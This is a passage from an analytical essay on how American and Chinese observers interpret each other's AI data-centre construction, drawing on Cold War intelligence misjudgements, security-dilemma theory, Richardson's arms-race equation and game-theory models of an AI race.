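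They also credit Stargate with features that a private venture doesn't have. They say it gives companies multi-year government contracts, puts AI on the same priority level as defence projects, and limits foreigners' seats on company boards. The first two closely resemble the commission's recommendation, which called for multi-year contracting authority and a top defence priority rating for AI supplies. Li and Yang, or a source they used, seem to have merged the proposal with the company announcement. If so, the recommendation affected how a Chinese state institute understood a set of commercial buildings, even though Congress had not adopted it.

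Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, also blurs the line between company and state. In an essay in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), a collection on AI in the two countries from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Lu presents Stargate as the means of carrying out a January 2025 presidential order on AI infrastructure. But President Biden signed that order a week before Stargate's backers announced the project with his successor, Donald Trump.

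Lu is much less alarmed than Li and Yang. In Lu's view, the United States is following a "model-centred" path, in which a handful of companies push their models as far as they can while the government plans, regulates and pays for basic research. This could produce breakthroughs, but it could also leave the country stuck if the companies have bet on the wrong technology. China spreads its effort over computing networks and practical uses, and its strategy documents don't explicitly mention AGI. Lu agrees with Strider and SCSP on that last point.

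Other Chinese writers, including the political economist Di Dongsheng, expect the American AI bubble to burst. Di's essay *China's AI Strategy*, which is available in English translation, urges China to compete for users in other countries. Someone who expects the bubble to burst would see a half-finished campus in Texas as a future bankruptcy. Plenty of Americans would agree, and Asia Times compares the spending to the dot-com and telecoms bubbles.

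### The Genesis Mission

In November 2025, Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, which is meant to speed up science by combining AI models with federal supercomputers and decades of government research data. The order describes the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department, which also runs America's nuclear weapons laboratories, is in charge, so a foreign government would have some reason for suspicion even without the comparison. However, the six priority fields are broad, such as biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The department had 270 days to demonstrate that the system worked.

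Three scholarly or press commentaries reached quite different conclusions about the comparison. Xin, Yao and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University in Shanghai accept it in *National Mobilization for the AI Era*, calling Genesis a nationwide mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme.

Li Yan directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank widely reported to belong to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In *America's Genesis Mission* (2025), Li writes that the Genesis Mission order is clearly aimed at China, although it names no country. But Li dismisses the Manhattan Project label as "little more than a political rallying point". The Manhattan Project was a secret wartime effort to solve one engineering problem, while AI develops in the open and has no single endpoint.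 Li also points out that the administration had cut research funding, that the power grid was ageing, and that government laboratories and technology companies would find it hard to share their data.

*Likening Trump's AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* (Zhang Zhipeng, 2025), a column in Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, goes further than the other two and describes Washington as a customer waiting in line to buy services from companies. In the 1940s the government owned the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents. The Genesis order directs officials to look for resources that companies might provide, and it makes the work subject to funding from Congress in six places.

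Li Yan's essay is probably the closest of the three to official thinking, but it was written for publication rather than as an internal assessment. It appeared in English on a website about US-China relations, and Li may have wanted to persuade Americans that the race was futile. Not everyone accepted that Washington had moved first. *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), a *South China Morning Post* report carried by The Star, describes Genesis as a response to "AI+", a programme that Beijing had launched three months earlier.

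### Slogans and photographs

Hardly any of these readings rest on satellite images. The table shows what each relied on.

| Reader | Kind of source | Main evidence | Purpose inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strider and SCSP | Intelligence firm and think tank | Company records, policies, advertisements | State campaign that benefits the PLA |
| Asia Times | Independent analyst | Reports on investment and idle capacity | Commerce and overbuilding |
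| Li and Yang | State research institute | Announcements and policies | Technological supremacy over China |
| Lu | University | Presidential orders and plans | A lead in AI through private companies |
| Xin and colleagues | University | The Genesis order | National mobilisation |
| Li Yan | Think tank linked to an intelligence agency | The Genesis order | Competition with China, plus a slogan |
| Epoch AI at Horinger | Research group | Satellite images | None, only capacity |

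Genesis is the clearest case of Chinese scholars responding more to official statements than to buildings. It began as an order to connect existing supercomputers, so there was no new giant campus to photograph when the Fudan scholars compared it to the Manhattan Project. Lu's essay of June 2026 discusses Stargate and Genesis at some length but doesn't mention Colossus 2, which was already one of the largest clusters in the world. Chinese academics often study American AI strategy by comparing official texts. Cai and Wang's *从技术到权力* ("from technology to power", 2026) cites one such analysis, which found that in Trump's second term the strategy became more confrontational and paid less attention to governance.

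Chinese officials seem to react to stated military purposes too. When Washington announced a missile shield, later called Golden Dome, both the Foreign Ministry and the Defence Ministry responded, according to the US Air Force's Air University (2025). In March 2026 a Chinese television reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated searches for weaknesses in China's power grids. The ministry's spokeswoman had a reply ready, published as *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), in which she called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace.

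The most worried Chinese readers can find much in American writing to support their fears. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* urges the Army to repeat its role in building the atomic bomb, securing sites and organising the work. ChinaTalk quotes a member of Trump's cabinet warning of an "AI arms race". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, in the same collection as Lu, complains that talk of winning the race now dominates American policy debates. Some of this language began with companies and their allies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Schmidt and SCSP among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking about China. SCSP, which had helped to promote the idea of a race, later co-wrote a study that found China was taking part in one.

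The Chinese reaction was probably a response to export controls as well as to American rhetoric. Li and Yang worried most about the controls, which were already keeping chips out of Chinese hands. They would probably have written much of what they did even if American officials had imposed the same restrictions without mentioning the Manhattan Project. The slogans and the restrictions arrived together, so it isn't possible to measure how much each contributed.

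Published comment is also a biased sample. Academics quote speeches because speeches are public, while military analysts who measure cooling towers don't usually publish their results. The Chinese armed forces' views of American clusters seem to be the least documented. An April 2025 editorial in the *PLA Daily*, quoted by Strider and SCSP, predicted that armies would "trade computing power for time", but it was about robots and unmanned weapons. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in the Tsinghua collection that each side treats the other's military AI as pressure to do more. His essay covers topics from logistics to nuclear deterrence but doesn't mention data centres.

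### Photographs of Nvidia and Apple

On 1 June 2026, the Chinese company Changguang Satellite posted detailed images of Silicon Valley on social media, but the technology sites they showed were offices rather than data centres. *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs* (Zhang Tong, 2026) reports that the images showed Nvidia's headquarters in Santa Clara, Apple's ring-shaped headquarters in Cupertino and the red-brick buildings of Santa Clara University. The US government had recently sanctioned the company for allegedly helping Iran. A spokesman called the release "routine satellite news" and said that anyone could obtain the company's images.

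The pictures show that Changguang can photograph an American corporate campus in detail and is happy for people to know it. This reveals little, since Western companies sell images of the same places. Nvidia designs its chips in Santa Clara but doesn't run its customers' giant clusters there, so an analyst couldn't use the pictures to estimate anyone's computing power.

Changguang may have been making a point about the sanctions. The timing fits, and Washington won't let China buy Nvidia's best chips. Iranian drones had hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf three months earlier, so an American might have seen the pictures as a veiled threat. But Changguang regularly posts views of places in the news, including a volcanic crater in Hawaii, New Delhi in a heatwave and stadiums being prepared for the World Cup. It could have included Nvidia and Apple because they are famous, without any political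 motive. Nothing in the report indicates that the Chinese government ordered the release, or that anybody chose the buildings as targets.

Monthly pictures of the chillers at Colossus 2, published with an estimate of how many chips the site holds, would have been more informative, because they would have shown that someone in China was measuring American clusters the way Epoch AI measures Chinese ones.

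## How well earlier judgements from visible facilities held up

Nobody can yet verify American and Chinese judgements about each other's data centres. Judgements about some older military sites can be checked because foreigners eventually got inside, the owner confessed, or later evidence accumulated. Six such cases involve American judgements about sites in the Soviet Union, North Korea or China.

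### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. They had good evidence that the missile worked, which came from monitoring test firings and photographing the test range, according to Kent's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1961), a draft briefing note for the head of the CIA. But hardly anyone knew how many launchers the Soviet Union had put in the field. According to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961), in 1960 the Army and Navy forecast that the Soviet Union would have 50 missiles on launchers by mid-1961, while the CIA forecast 150 and the Air Force 200.

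The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the higher estimates of Soviet missile numbers. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, attributes the overestimate to deceptive Soviet announcements, secrecy, scarce intelligence and biased analysis. It credits the U-2 spy plane and the Corona satellites with correcting the error.

By September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), a secret document since published by the Office of the Historian, explains that analysts knew what to look for because launch sites in the field closely resembled those at the test ranges. They thought they had good coverage of more than half of the areas most likely to contain them. Air Force intelligence disagreed and estimated about 50 launchers. The real number was four,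 according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*. A later American estimate published by the Office of the Historian also gives four launchers, at a single complex, not counting those at the test range.

The agencies guessed correctly that the first missile was too cumbersome to deploy widely and that Soviet leaders were waiting for a better one. They still expected Moscow to want several hundred launchers, and by mid-1964 they counted 205 to 235. They had badly misjudged the timing, though their view of Soviet ambitions was roughly right. The new evidence hardly changed their estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within range of Europe.

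### A rocket engine at Semipalatinsk

Major General George Keegan, who ran Air Force intelligence until January 1977, believed that the Soviet Union was developing a particle-beam weapon at a site south of Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. In theory, such a weapon could destroy missiles in flight. The trade journal *Aviation Week* published the case in May 1977. A tour of the site later showed that it was a test centre for rocket engines in which a nuclear reactor heats hydrogen. *The Death-Beam Gap* (Pike, 1992) reviewed the evidence after that tour.

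| What American sensors detected | How Keegan's side read it | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| A 700-foot building with very thick walls | A particle accelerator and its power supply | A hall serving three test reactors |
| Steel spheres, about 18 metres across, for chambers cut into granite | Stores for the energy of nuclear explosions | Tanks for liquid hydrogen |
| Tank cars of liquid hydrogen | Supplies for pumping out the beam's tubes | Deliveries for the tanks |
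| Precise rings of sensors around the building | Instruments for tracking the beam | Radiation monitors |
| Large hydrogen flames | Energy released in beam tests | Engine tests |

Most of the government disagreed with Keegan at the time. President Carter, the defence secretary and the CIA all denied that there had been a breakthrough, and a former head of the Defense Intelligence Agency objected that the argument stacked one worst-case assumption on another. The CIA called the site "Unidentified Research and Development Facility Three". The publicity still helped bring about a large expansion of American research on beam weapons, including a space-based laser project that began in 1978.

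Pike found no indication that anyone had suggested a nuclear rocket. The United States had cancelled its own nuclear rocket programme, the Soviet Union had never announced one, and Soviet engineers scheduled reactor tests for times when American imaging satellites could not see the site. Bayesian updating is weak here in practice because it compares only the explanations that somebody has thought of. There were also fewer independent clues than there seemed to be. Three of the five rows in the table have one cause, because a facility that burns a lot of hydrogen needs tanks, deliveries and somewhere to burn it.

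Keegan was partly right. Soviet scientists had used a reactor there to test ideas for reactor-powered lasers as well. Pike also couldn't reconcile the engine tests American intelligence reported in the mid-1970s with the dates the Soviets later gave.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

In July 1983 American analysts spotted a huge half-built radar at Abalakovo, north of the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk. The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984) describes how they worked out its function from its shape. The receiver building was 95 metres long and looked likely to reach 86 metres in height, the same as at three known radars for detecting a missile attack. The antennas leaned back by 20 degrees, which suits a radar watching for warheads coming over the horizon. Near Moscow, the radars that managed missile defences leaned back by 25 degrees,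 and one that guided interceptors leaned back by 30. The analysts concluded that Abalakovo was for early warning.

Under the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, an early-warning radar had to be on the edge of the country and face outward. The Krasnoyarsk radar was about 760 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia, so it would breach the treaty if it was meant for early warning. The Soviet government said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed inland.

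American officials agreed that the radar was a violation but disagreed about what it was a step towards. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* described it as a possible "battle manager" for a nationwide missile defence, a possibility the Defense Department also stressed. *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (Gordon, 1986) reported that some intelligence analysts doubted this because an enemy could easily destroy such a large fixed target.

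The duller explanation was correct. The radar closed a gap in early-warning coverage, and its builders had chosen an illegal site to be near transport and save money. An internal CIA report had already concluded this in June 1986, according to Hoffman's *The Glasnost tours* (2010). A legal site farther north, such as Norilsk, would have meant building in brutal weather without infrastructure, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), which draws on an account by two former Soviet experts. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, adds that the space-tracking story was partly true, since the radar would have tracked satellites too, but it was of the same type as the early-warning radars elsewhere.

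Soviet officials knew all this well before they said so. In December 1986 Katayev (1986), who worked for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote in an internal note that the radar contradicted the treaty. The following September, members of Congress visited the site and their party took more than 1,000 photographs. Two months later the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, and five colleagues were still seeking an American concession. Their memo, the National Security Archive's *Considerations on issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*, suggests freezing work on the radar if the Americans froze work on one of theirs in Britain.

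Shevardnadze admitted the violation to the Soviet parliament in October 1989. He said the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters with this station", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. Hoffman finds that claim hard to believe, given the memo.

The antenna's angle was a good index in Jervis's sense, because it determines which part of the sky the radar can watch. The outside of a data centre has no comparable feature. The treaty also helped, because it made the radar's legality depend on its location.

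### The lasers at Sary Shagan

In 1985 the Pentagon claimed that the Soviet Union had two ground-based lasers that could attack satellites. Its booklet, *Soviet Military Power*, included a drawing of a domed building at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan firing a white beam into the sky.

The Soviet physicist Yevgeny Velikhov wanted to invite Americans to visit Soviet installations. In February 1987 party officials advised against it, in a note that the National Security Archive has published as *On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*. They said one of the installations looked "like a museum item" and another used a laser of only about 5 kilowatts. They thought visitors would conclude either that Soviet technology was extremely backward or that the good equipment was somewhere else. The Central Committee rejected Velikhov's proposal.

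Two years later the visit went ahead. Cochran, Paine and von Hippel (1989), in *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym*, describe 19 ruby lasers with an average power of 5 watts each, a 20-kilowatt carbon dioxide laser that delivered only 1 or 2 kilowatts to its aiming mirrors, and a computer that read punched cards. Their hosts said the site was for laser radar research and that they had never managed to track a satellite continuously. The visitors' organisation calculated that the laser would need to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite.

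The Pentagon watched the visitors' videotape and said it confirmed the original claim. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat, Pentagon Says* (1989) also quotes Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, who thought the visitors had been duped and seen only part of a much larger programme. This was very close to what the party officials had predicted. The argument was still going in 2014, when Benford, in *Russia and the US in the Cold War arms race*, pointed out that the Soviets had had two years to remove anything they wanted to hide.

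That is possible, but the 1987 note makes it less likely, since it was written for Soviet leaders and there was no reason to mislead them about the lasers' age. The note also supports the Pentagon's view of the site's purpose, describing the 5-kilowatt installation as a mock-up of a guidance system for laser weapons. The visitors also saw a huge unfinished underground room, which their hosts said had been meant for a high-powered laser around 1970. The Soviet Union had wanted a laser weapon, but the equipment on show was far from one.

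### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In 1998 the United States suspected North Korea of hiding a nuclear site under a mountain at Kumchang-ri. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the evidence included dams and a pipeline that could have been part of a cooling system, and vast amounts of excavated soil, enough to suggest room for a reactor or a plutonium extraction plant. Quinones, a former State Department desk officer for North Korea, was more cautious. He noted in *North Korea's Underground Construction* that the country put all sorts of things underground, and he wanted an inspection before anyone drew conclusions.

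North Korea said the site was for storing food and asked for $300 million to let Americans in. It eventually settled for 600,000 tons of food aid, worth about $300 million.

In May 1999 a team of 14 Americans found a large, empty tunnel complex. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) quotes State Department spokesman James Rubin as saying that construction was unfinished and had not reached the stage at which relevant equipment would be expected. The State Department (2000) announced that a second team visited a year later and found nothing had changed.

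According to NTI, the inspectors concluded that the site was not nuclear-related. They had certainly shown that it contained no reactor. Their evidence about its intended use was weaker, because an unfinished tunnel meant for a reactor might look much like one meant for rice. North Korea could also have changed its plans once it knew that Americans were watching. Even without settling the question of intent, the inspections were valuable because they removed the immediate danger of acting on a false belief.

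### China's missile silos

In the summer of 2021, American researchers outside the intelligence agencies found what looked like three fields of missile silos under construction in northern China. The Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* (2021) estimates 119 silos near Yumen and 110 near Hami, with a possible third field in Inner Mongolia. As of that autumn, China had neither confirmed nor denied that the holes were for missiles, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A Closer Look at China's Missile Silo Construction* (2021).

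The identification has held up so far. In December 2025 Reuters reported on a draft Pentagon study that found China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into the three fields. *China likely loaded more than 100 ICBMs in silo fields* (Ali, 2025) adds that Beijing has called reports of a military buildup attempts to "smear and defame China". The Federation of American Scientists, which watches the fields with commercial satellites, said its own images did not yet provide enough evidence of the loading, so outsiders have to rely partly on the Pentagon's secret sources. If the true figure is not much above 100, most of the silos are still empty.

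The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten* (2021) called China's reason for wanting so many silos something of a mystery. One explanation, reported by Asia Times, is that China fears an American first strike and wants more of its missiles to survive one. More silos would serve that aim, but they would also suit a government that wanted to take bigger risks elsewhere, and satellite images can't show which motive China had.

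### Errors about capability and errors about purpose

Each judgement in the table has two scores. "Purpose" covers what the facility was for and, where disputed, what larger plan it belonged to.

| Judgement | Capability | Purpose | What resolved the doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile forecasts, 1960 | Wrong: 50 to 200 launchers, against about four in the field | Right: Moscow wanted a large force | More imagery |
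| Missile estimate, 1961 | Much closer: 10 to 25 | Right | Later intelligence |
| Semipalatinsk as a beam weapon | Wrong | Wrong | A visit, after 15 years |
| Krasnoyarsk as an early-warning radar | Right | Right | An admission, after six years |
| Krasnoyarsk as a step to nationwide defence | Overstated | Probably wrong | The admission and Soviet insiders' accounts |
| Sary Shagan as a working weapon | Wrong by a factor of about 1,000 | Partly right: weapons research | A visit and Soviet documents, though the Pentagon didn't accept the visit |
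| Kumchang-ri as a nuclear site | Wrong in 1999: empty tunnels | Unresolved | Two visits, for capability only |
| Chinese silo fields | Right about the silos, less certain about the missiles | Right about their use, open about the motive | More imagery and secret intelligence, with no visit or admission |

Errors about capability were at least as large as errors about purpose, but better photographs could correct them. They were enough to bring the estimated number of missiles down from the hundreds, and a country with good satellites can count silos. At Semipalatinsk, where the dispute was over purpose, Keegan misinterpreted the additional photographs too. Such disputes mostly ended when someone went inside the facility or its owner told the truth about it.

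The worst miscount came from forecasting what the Soviet Union would build rather than counting what it had built. Estimates of computing capacity run much the same risk when they add up announced campuses, as Strider did for over half of its Chinese total. That method is closer to what the forecasters did in 1960. An analyst who measures four cooled buildings at Horinger is counting what exists, as the agencies were in September 1961.

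Owners' boasts and denials were both unreliable. Khrushchev exaggerated the missiles, Soviet diplomats misdescribed the radar, and the party officials who discussed Sary Shagan were too embarrassed to show how weak the lasers were. A boast or denial from Beijing or Washington about a data centre would deserve little weight by itself.

These cases don't show that analysts usually exaggerate, and they can't be used to calculate an error rate. People remember the missile gap and the death beam because they were embarrassing, while thousands of correct identifications of airfields and shipyards never became famous. Because the list covers only visible facilities, it excludes sites that satellites missed. It also leaves out how Moscow and Beijing judged American sites.

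Most of these facilities also had few civilian uses. A missile silo has no other use, so analysts who recognised one knew its function, though not necessarily the motive behind it. Tunnels have many uses, and two inspections at Kumchang-ri didn't establish the intended one. Data centres are even harder to judge because they can switch between civilian and military work. At Sary Shagan, visitors could see that the lasers were too weak to be weapons. Inspectors at a data centre could count the chips, but they would also need to know what the chips were running, which is the harder part of any inspection scheme for AI.

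Correcting a mistaken judgement can also take years. It took 15 years to settle what Semipalatinsk was, and the United States had started its own beam-weapon projects within about a year of Keegan's claims becoming public. Companies can build a giant AI campus within a few years, so a rival could respond to a mistaken reading long before anyone could correct it.

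## Whether one side's buildout drives the other's

A state that misreads a rival's data centres may respond by building more of its own. The rival can photograph those too, and may build more in turn. Both could end up with far more computing power than they wanted and feel no safer, a pattern known as the security dilemma. It is hard to tell whether this is happening between the United States and China, because commercial demand can make both sides build just as fast.

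### Jervis's two variables

Robert Jervis gave the standard account in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). He argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether offence has the advantage and whether offensive weapons and policies look different from defensive ones. To assess the first, he asked whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on attacking forces, and whether there is an advantage in striking first.

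| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Offence and defence look alike | Doubly dangerous | A dilemma, but both states can often be safe at once |
| They look different | No dilemma, though an aggressor may still attack | Doubly stable |

Outsiders struggle to tell whether a compute cluster is meant for offense or defense. Military computing is hard to distinguish from civilian computing, and even if outsiders knew that a cluster was military, they couldn't see whether it was being used to find software flaws to patch or to exploit.

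The column depends on what future AI can do. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the possibility that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly every mental task, would let its first owner disable a rival's nuclear deterrent, giving offence an enormous advantage. James Fearon, who developed the theory of costly signals, disagrees in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He argues that invading a nuclear power would still be too dangerous, whatever AI the invader had, because the defender could cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle warheads into enemy cities if missile defences became too good. If Fearon is right, clusters fall in the milder top-right box. But governments act on what they believe, and no one can determine from photographs of a cluster whether he is right.

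### Richardson's equation

Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker, wrote the best-known equation for an arms race:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is a state's stock of arms (in this case, computing capacity), y is its rival's stock, and dx/dt is the rate at which x grows. The term ky is the state's reaction to its rival's stock, and k is the strength of that reaction. The term ax is fatigue, the slowing effect of cost, upkeep and political opposition, which increases with the state's own stock. The last term, g, covers every reason to build that doesn't depend on the rival's stock. Richardson had old grievances in mind, but for data centres the biggest such reason is commercial demand.

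The rival has a matching equation. If the two states have the same k and a, both stocks grow without limit when k is larger than a. If k is smaller and g is constant, they level off at g ÷ (a − k).

Suppose two states start with 10 gigawatts each and adjust once a year (the numbers are invented). In the first case they only react to each other, with k = 0.7, a = 0.2 and g = 0. Each one's growth in the first year is:

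0.7 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 + 0 = 5 gigawatts

In the second case they ignore each other, so k = 0. Fatigue is the same, and commercial demand adds 7 gigawatts in the first year and 50% more each year after that:

0 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 + 7 = 5 gigawatts

The curves stay identical in every later year unless something interrupts the pattern, such as the rival stopping at 10 gigawatts.

| Year | Reaction only | Commercial demand only | Reaction only, rival stops | Commercial demand only, rival stops |
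|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 19 | 22.5 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 33.8 | 22.2 | 33.8 |

A slump in demand would be just as useful a test, since it would slow two states that were building to meet demand but not two that were racing each other. Without an interruption, an analyst has to look at who pays for the clusters, what reasons they give, and whether one side's plans came before or after the other's.

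Relative size is also a clue. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has about seven times China's computing capacity. If American capacity grew by 50% a year purely in reaction to China, with fatigue of 0.2 as before, k would have to be about 4.9, and the United States would add a net 3.5 gigawatts a year for every gigawatt China had. China could grow at the same rate in reaction to the United States with a k of only 0.1. American capacity could therefore easily be a cause of Chinese construction, but Chinese capacity is an unlikely cause of American construction unless Americans are reacting to what they expect China to build later.

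### Who is spending, and why

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025 and planned about $725 billion for 2026, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). On earnings calls in 2025, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet told investors that demand for cloud computing exceeded what they could supply. The US government talks more about rivalry, and titled its July 2025 AI Action Plan "Winning the Race", but private companies pay for most of the data centers.

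Executives also talk about a race. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites Google's co-founder Sergey Brin, who pushed the company's AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Most of Brin's competitors were probably American, so Richardson's k, which measures how strongly one side reacts to the other's buildup, may well be larger between Google and OpenAI than between Washington and Beijing.

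The best-known figure for China comes from Bloomberg, which reported in June 2026 that Beijing was drafting a plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) over five years on a national network of AI data centres. According to The Next Web's *China is drafting a $295bn plan to build AI data centres* (2026), state telecoms companies would run most of the network, government debt would pay for much of it, and Chinese suppliers would provide at least 80% of the core technology. The figure excludes private spending by companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, and data centres are cheaper to build in China. Even so, the American companies' planned spending increase from 2025 to 2026, about $315 billion, is larger than the five-year Chinese plan.

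The number was also not new. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had projected 2 trillion yuan in January 2025. Fan (2025), in *National data infra design underway*, reports their reasons, which were to help companies use data and to support economic growth. The government issued the guideline behind that projection on 6 January, two weeks before Stargate's backers announced their project, so Stargate can't have prompted it. (The January figure was for data infrastructure in general, so the two plans may not match exactly.)

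In July 2026 the planning agency gave a figure twice as large. It expects 4 trillion yuan ($589 billion) of new investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). The larger figure may not be an escalation, because the agency expects companies to provide most of the money, and the earlier plan left out private spending. Computing is also one of six kinds of infrastructure in a programme that is expected to attract 25 trillion yuan in total, according to Caixin's *China’s Next Infrastructure Push Is Bigger — and More Complicated* (2026). Underground pipes are due to get 5 trillion, more than computing. The programme's stated aim is to raise domestic demand and stabilise growth, and the spending would look much the same whether that was the real aim or Beijing was hiding a military motive.

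China's target for AI computing capacity requires much slower growth than the country achieved in the past year. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) puts China's capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, up 177% in a year. If that is all 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 2.2 million H100s, or one and a half times Colossus 2. Ma's *China to invest 3.8 trillion yuan in information infrastructure by 2030* (2026) reports that the industry ministry wants 9,800 exaflops by 2030, which would take growth of about 40% a year. A government determined to match the American clusters would presumably have aimed higher, unless it doubted that it could get the chips.

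American export controls affect several terms of the equation. They increase fatigue, because chips become scarcer and more expensive. They also give Beijing a grievance in Richardson's original sense, and the 80% rule looks more like a response to the controls than an attempt to match the number of American data centres. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China writes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* that the controls are also pushing planners to get more out of existing hardware by pooling it and sending work to underused centres. The plan also tries to stop local officials from wasting money on badly planned data centres. Local governments had rushed to build them to meet official targets, often without checking whether the local grid could power them, so some of the growth came from pressures inside China.

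The controls also provide a rough version of the test in the table. If American companies were mainly reacting to Chinese capacity, holding China back should have slowed their spending. Instead, it is set to rise by 77% in a year. This test is weak because the controls slowed China without stopping it, but the result is what we would expect if commercial demand were driving the spending.

### China as an argument for building in America

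Rivalry with China may still speed up American construction through domestic politics. Local opposition is part of the fatigue term in Richardson's equation, and in a Gallup survey in May 2026, 71% of Americans opposed building data centres in their communities. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* reports that industry groups blame some of this opposition on social media accounts linked to China. The groups' examples include posts from Bangladesh, Poland and Africa, and they admit they can't say exactly how many come from China or its proxies. Data centre opponents reply that their neighbours' worries about electricity bills, water and noise are real.

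Experts interviewed in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) thought it far-fetched that China was meaningfully driving the backlash. Samm Sacks, one of those experts, said that Chinese state media was probably taking advantage of an existing argument. The head of the American Edge Project, a pro-technology group, wrote that "Beijing cannot out-build us" and was therefore trying to persuade Americans to restrain themselves. This is an odd argument for an arms race because it assumes the rival can't keep up. If it helps developers get permits, China will have contributed to American compute growth without expanding its own compute.

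### Game theory and the value of seeing a rival

Several researchers have modelled the race formally, and they disagree about whether it helps for each side to see what the other has.

Katzke and Futerman take the usual case for an American race to ASI and turn its assumptions against it. They assume that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, that states know this, and that states care most about survival. A race could then provoke a war, produce a system that nobody controls, or give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Both states would therefore prefer that neither raced. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma and illustrate it with these payoffs, State A's first:

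| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

(Their own table has the 2 and the 0 the other way round. In the usual reading, with the row player's payoff first, that would make holding back the best choice whatever the rival did, which contradicts their text.)

Let p be the probability that the rival holds back. State A should hold back too if 10p is greater than 2p + (1 − p), that is, if p is above 1/9, or about 11%. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. However, the threshold depends heavily on the payoff for holding back alone, which is set at zero. If that payoff were −50, because holding back alone meant subjugation, A would need to be about 86% sure of its rival. A figure like −50 is not obviously unreasonable, since Katzke and Futerman assume that ASI would put the loser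 at the winner's mercy.

In this model, each side races less when it can see what the other is building. Katzke and Futerman expect an ASI project to need huge data centres that satellites would easily find. They also assume that those sites can be told apart from civilian ones, but companies have already built enormous clusters for paying customers. A state could therefore know the size of every data centre its rival has and still not know whether the rival was holding back from building ASI.

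Knowing a rival's capacity could also help by persuading a government to wait. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% risk of losing control of its own ASI and a 20% risk that China will build ASI if the United States doesn't. A government that cares only about its own survival would go ahead. If satellite estimates convinced it that the Chinese risk was 5%, then by the same reasoning it would wait.

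The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues allows for either kind of game. Two identical countries each choose a baseline or an accelerated programme. The first to reach AGI gets A, the other gets B, and both pay a cost c if either has accelerated. A country that stays at the baseline while the other accelerates has a probability x of winning, which is below one half. Acceleration is the best choice whatever the rival does if

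(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left-hand side is 16. When c is 10, this is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries accelerate. When c is 30, both would stay at the baseline as long as each trusted the other to do so. Seeing the rival would help only in the second case, and even then satellite images might not show what matters. Accelerating in this model means moving resources away from reducing risk, and nobody can tell from a data center's chillers how many people inside are working on safety.

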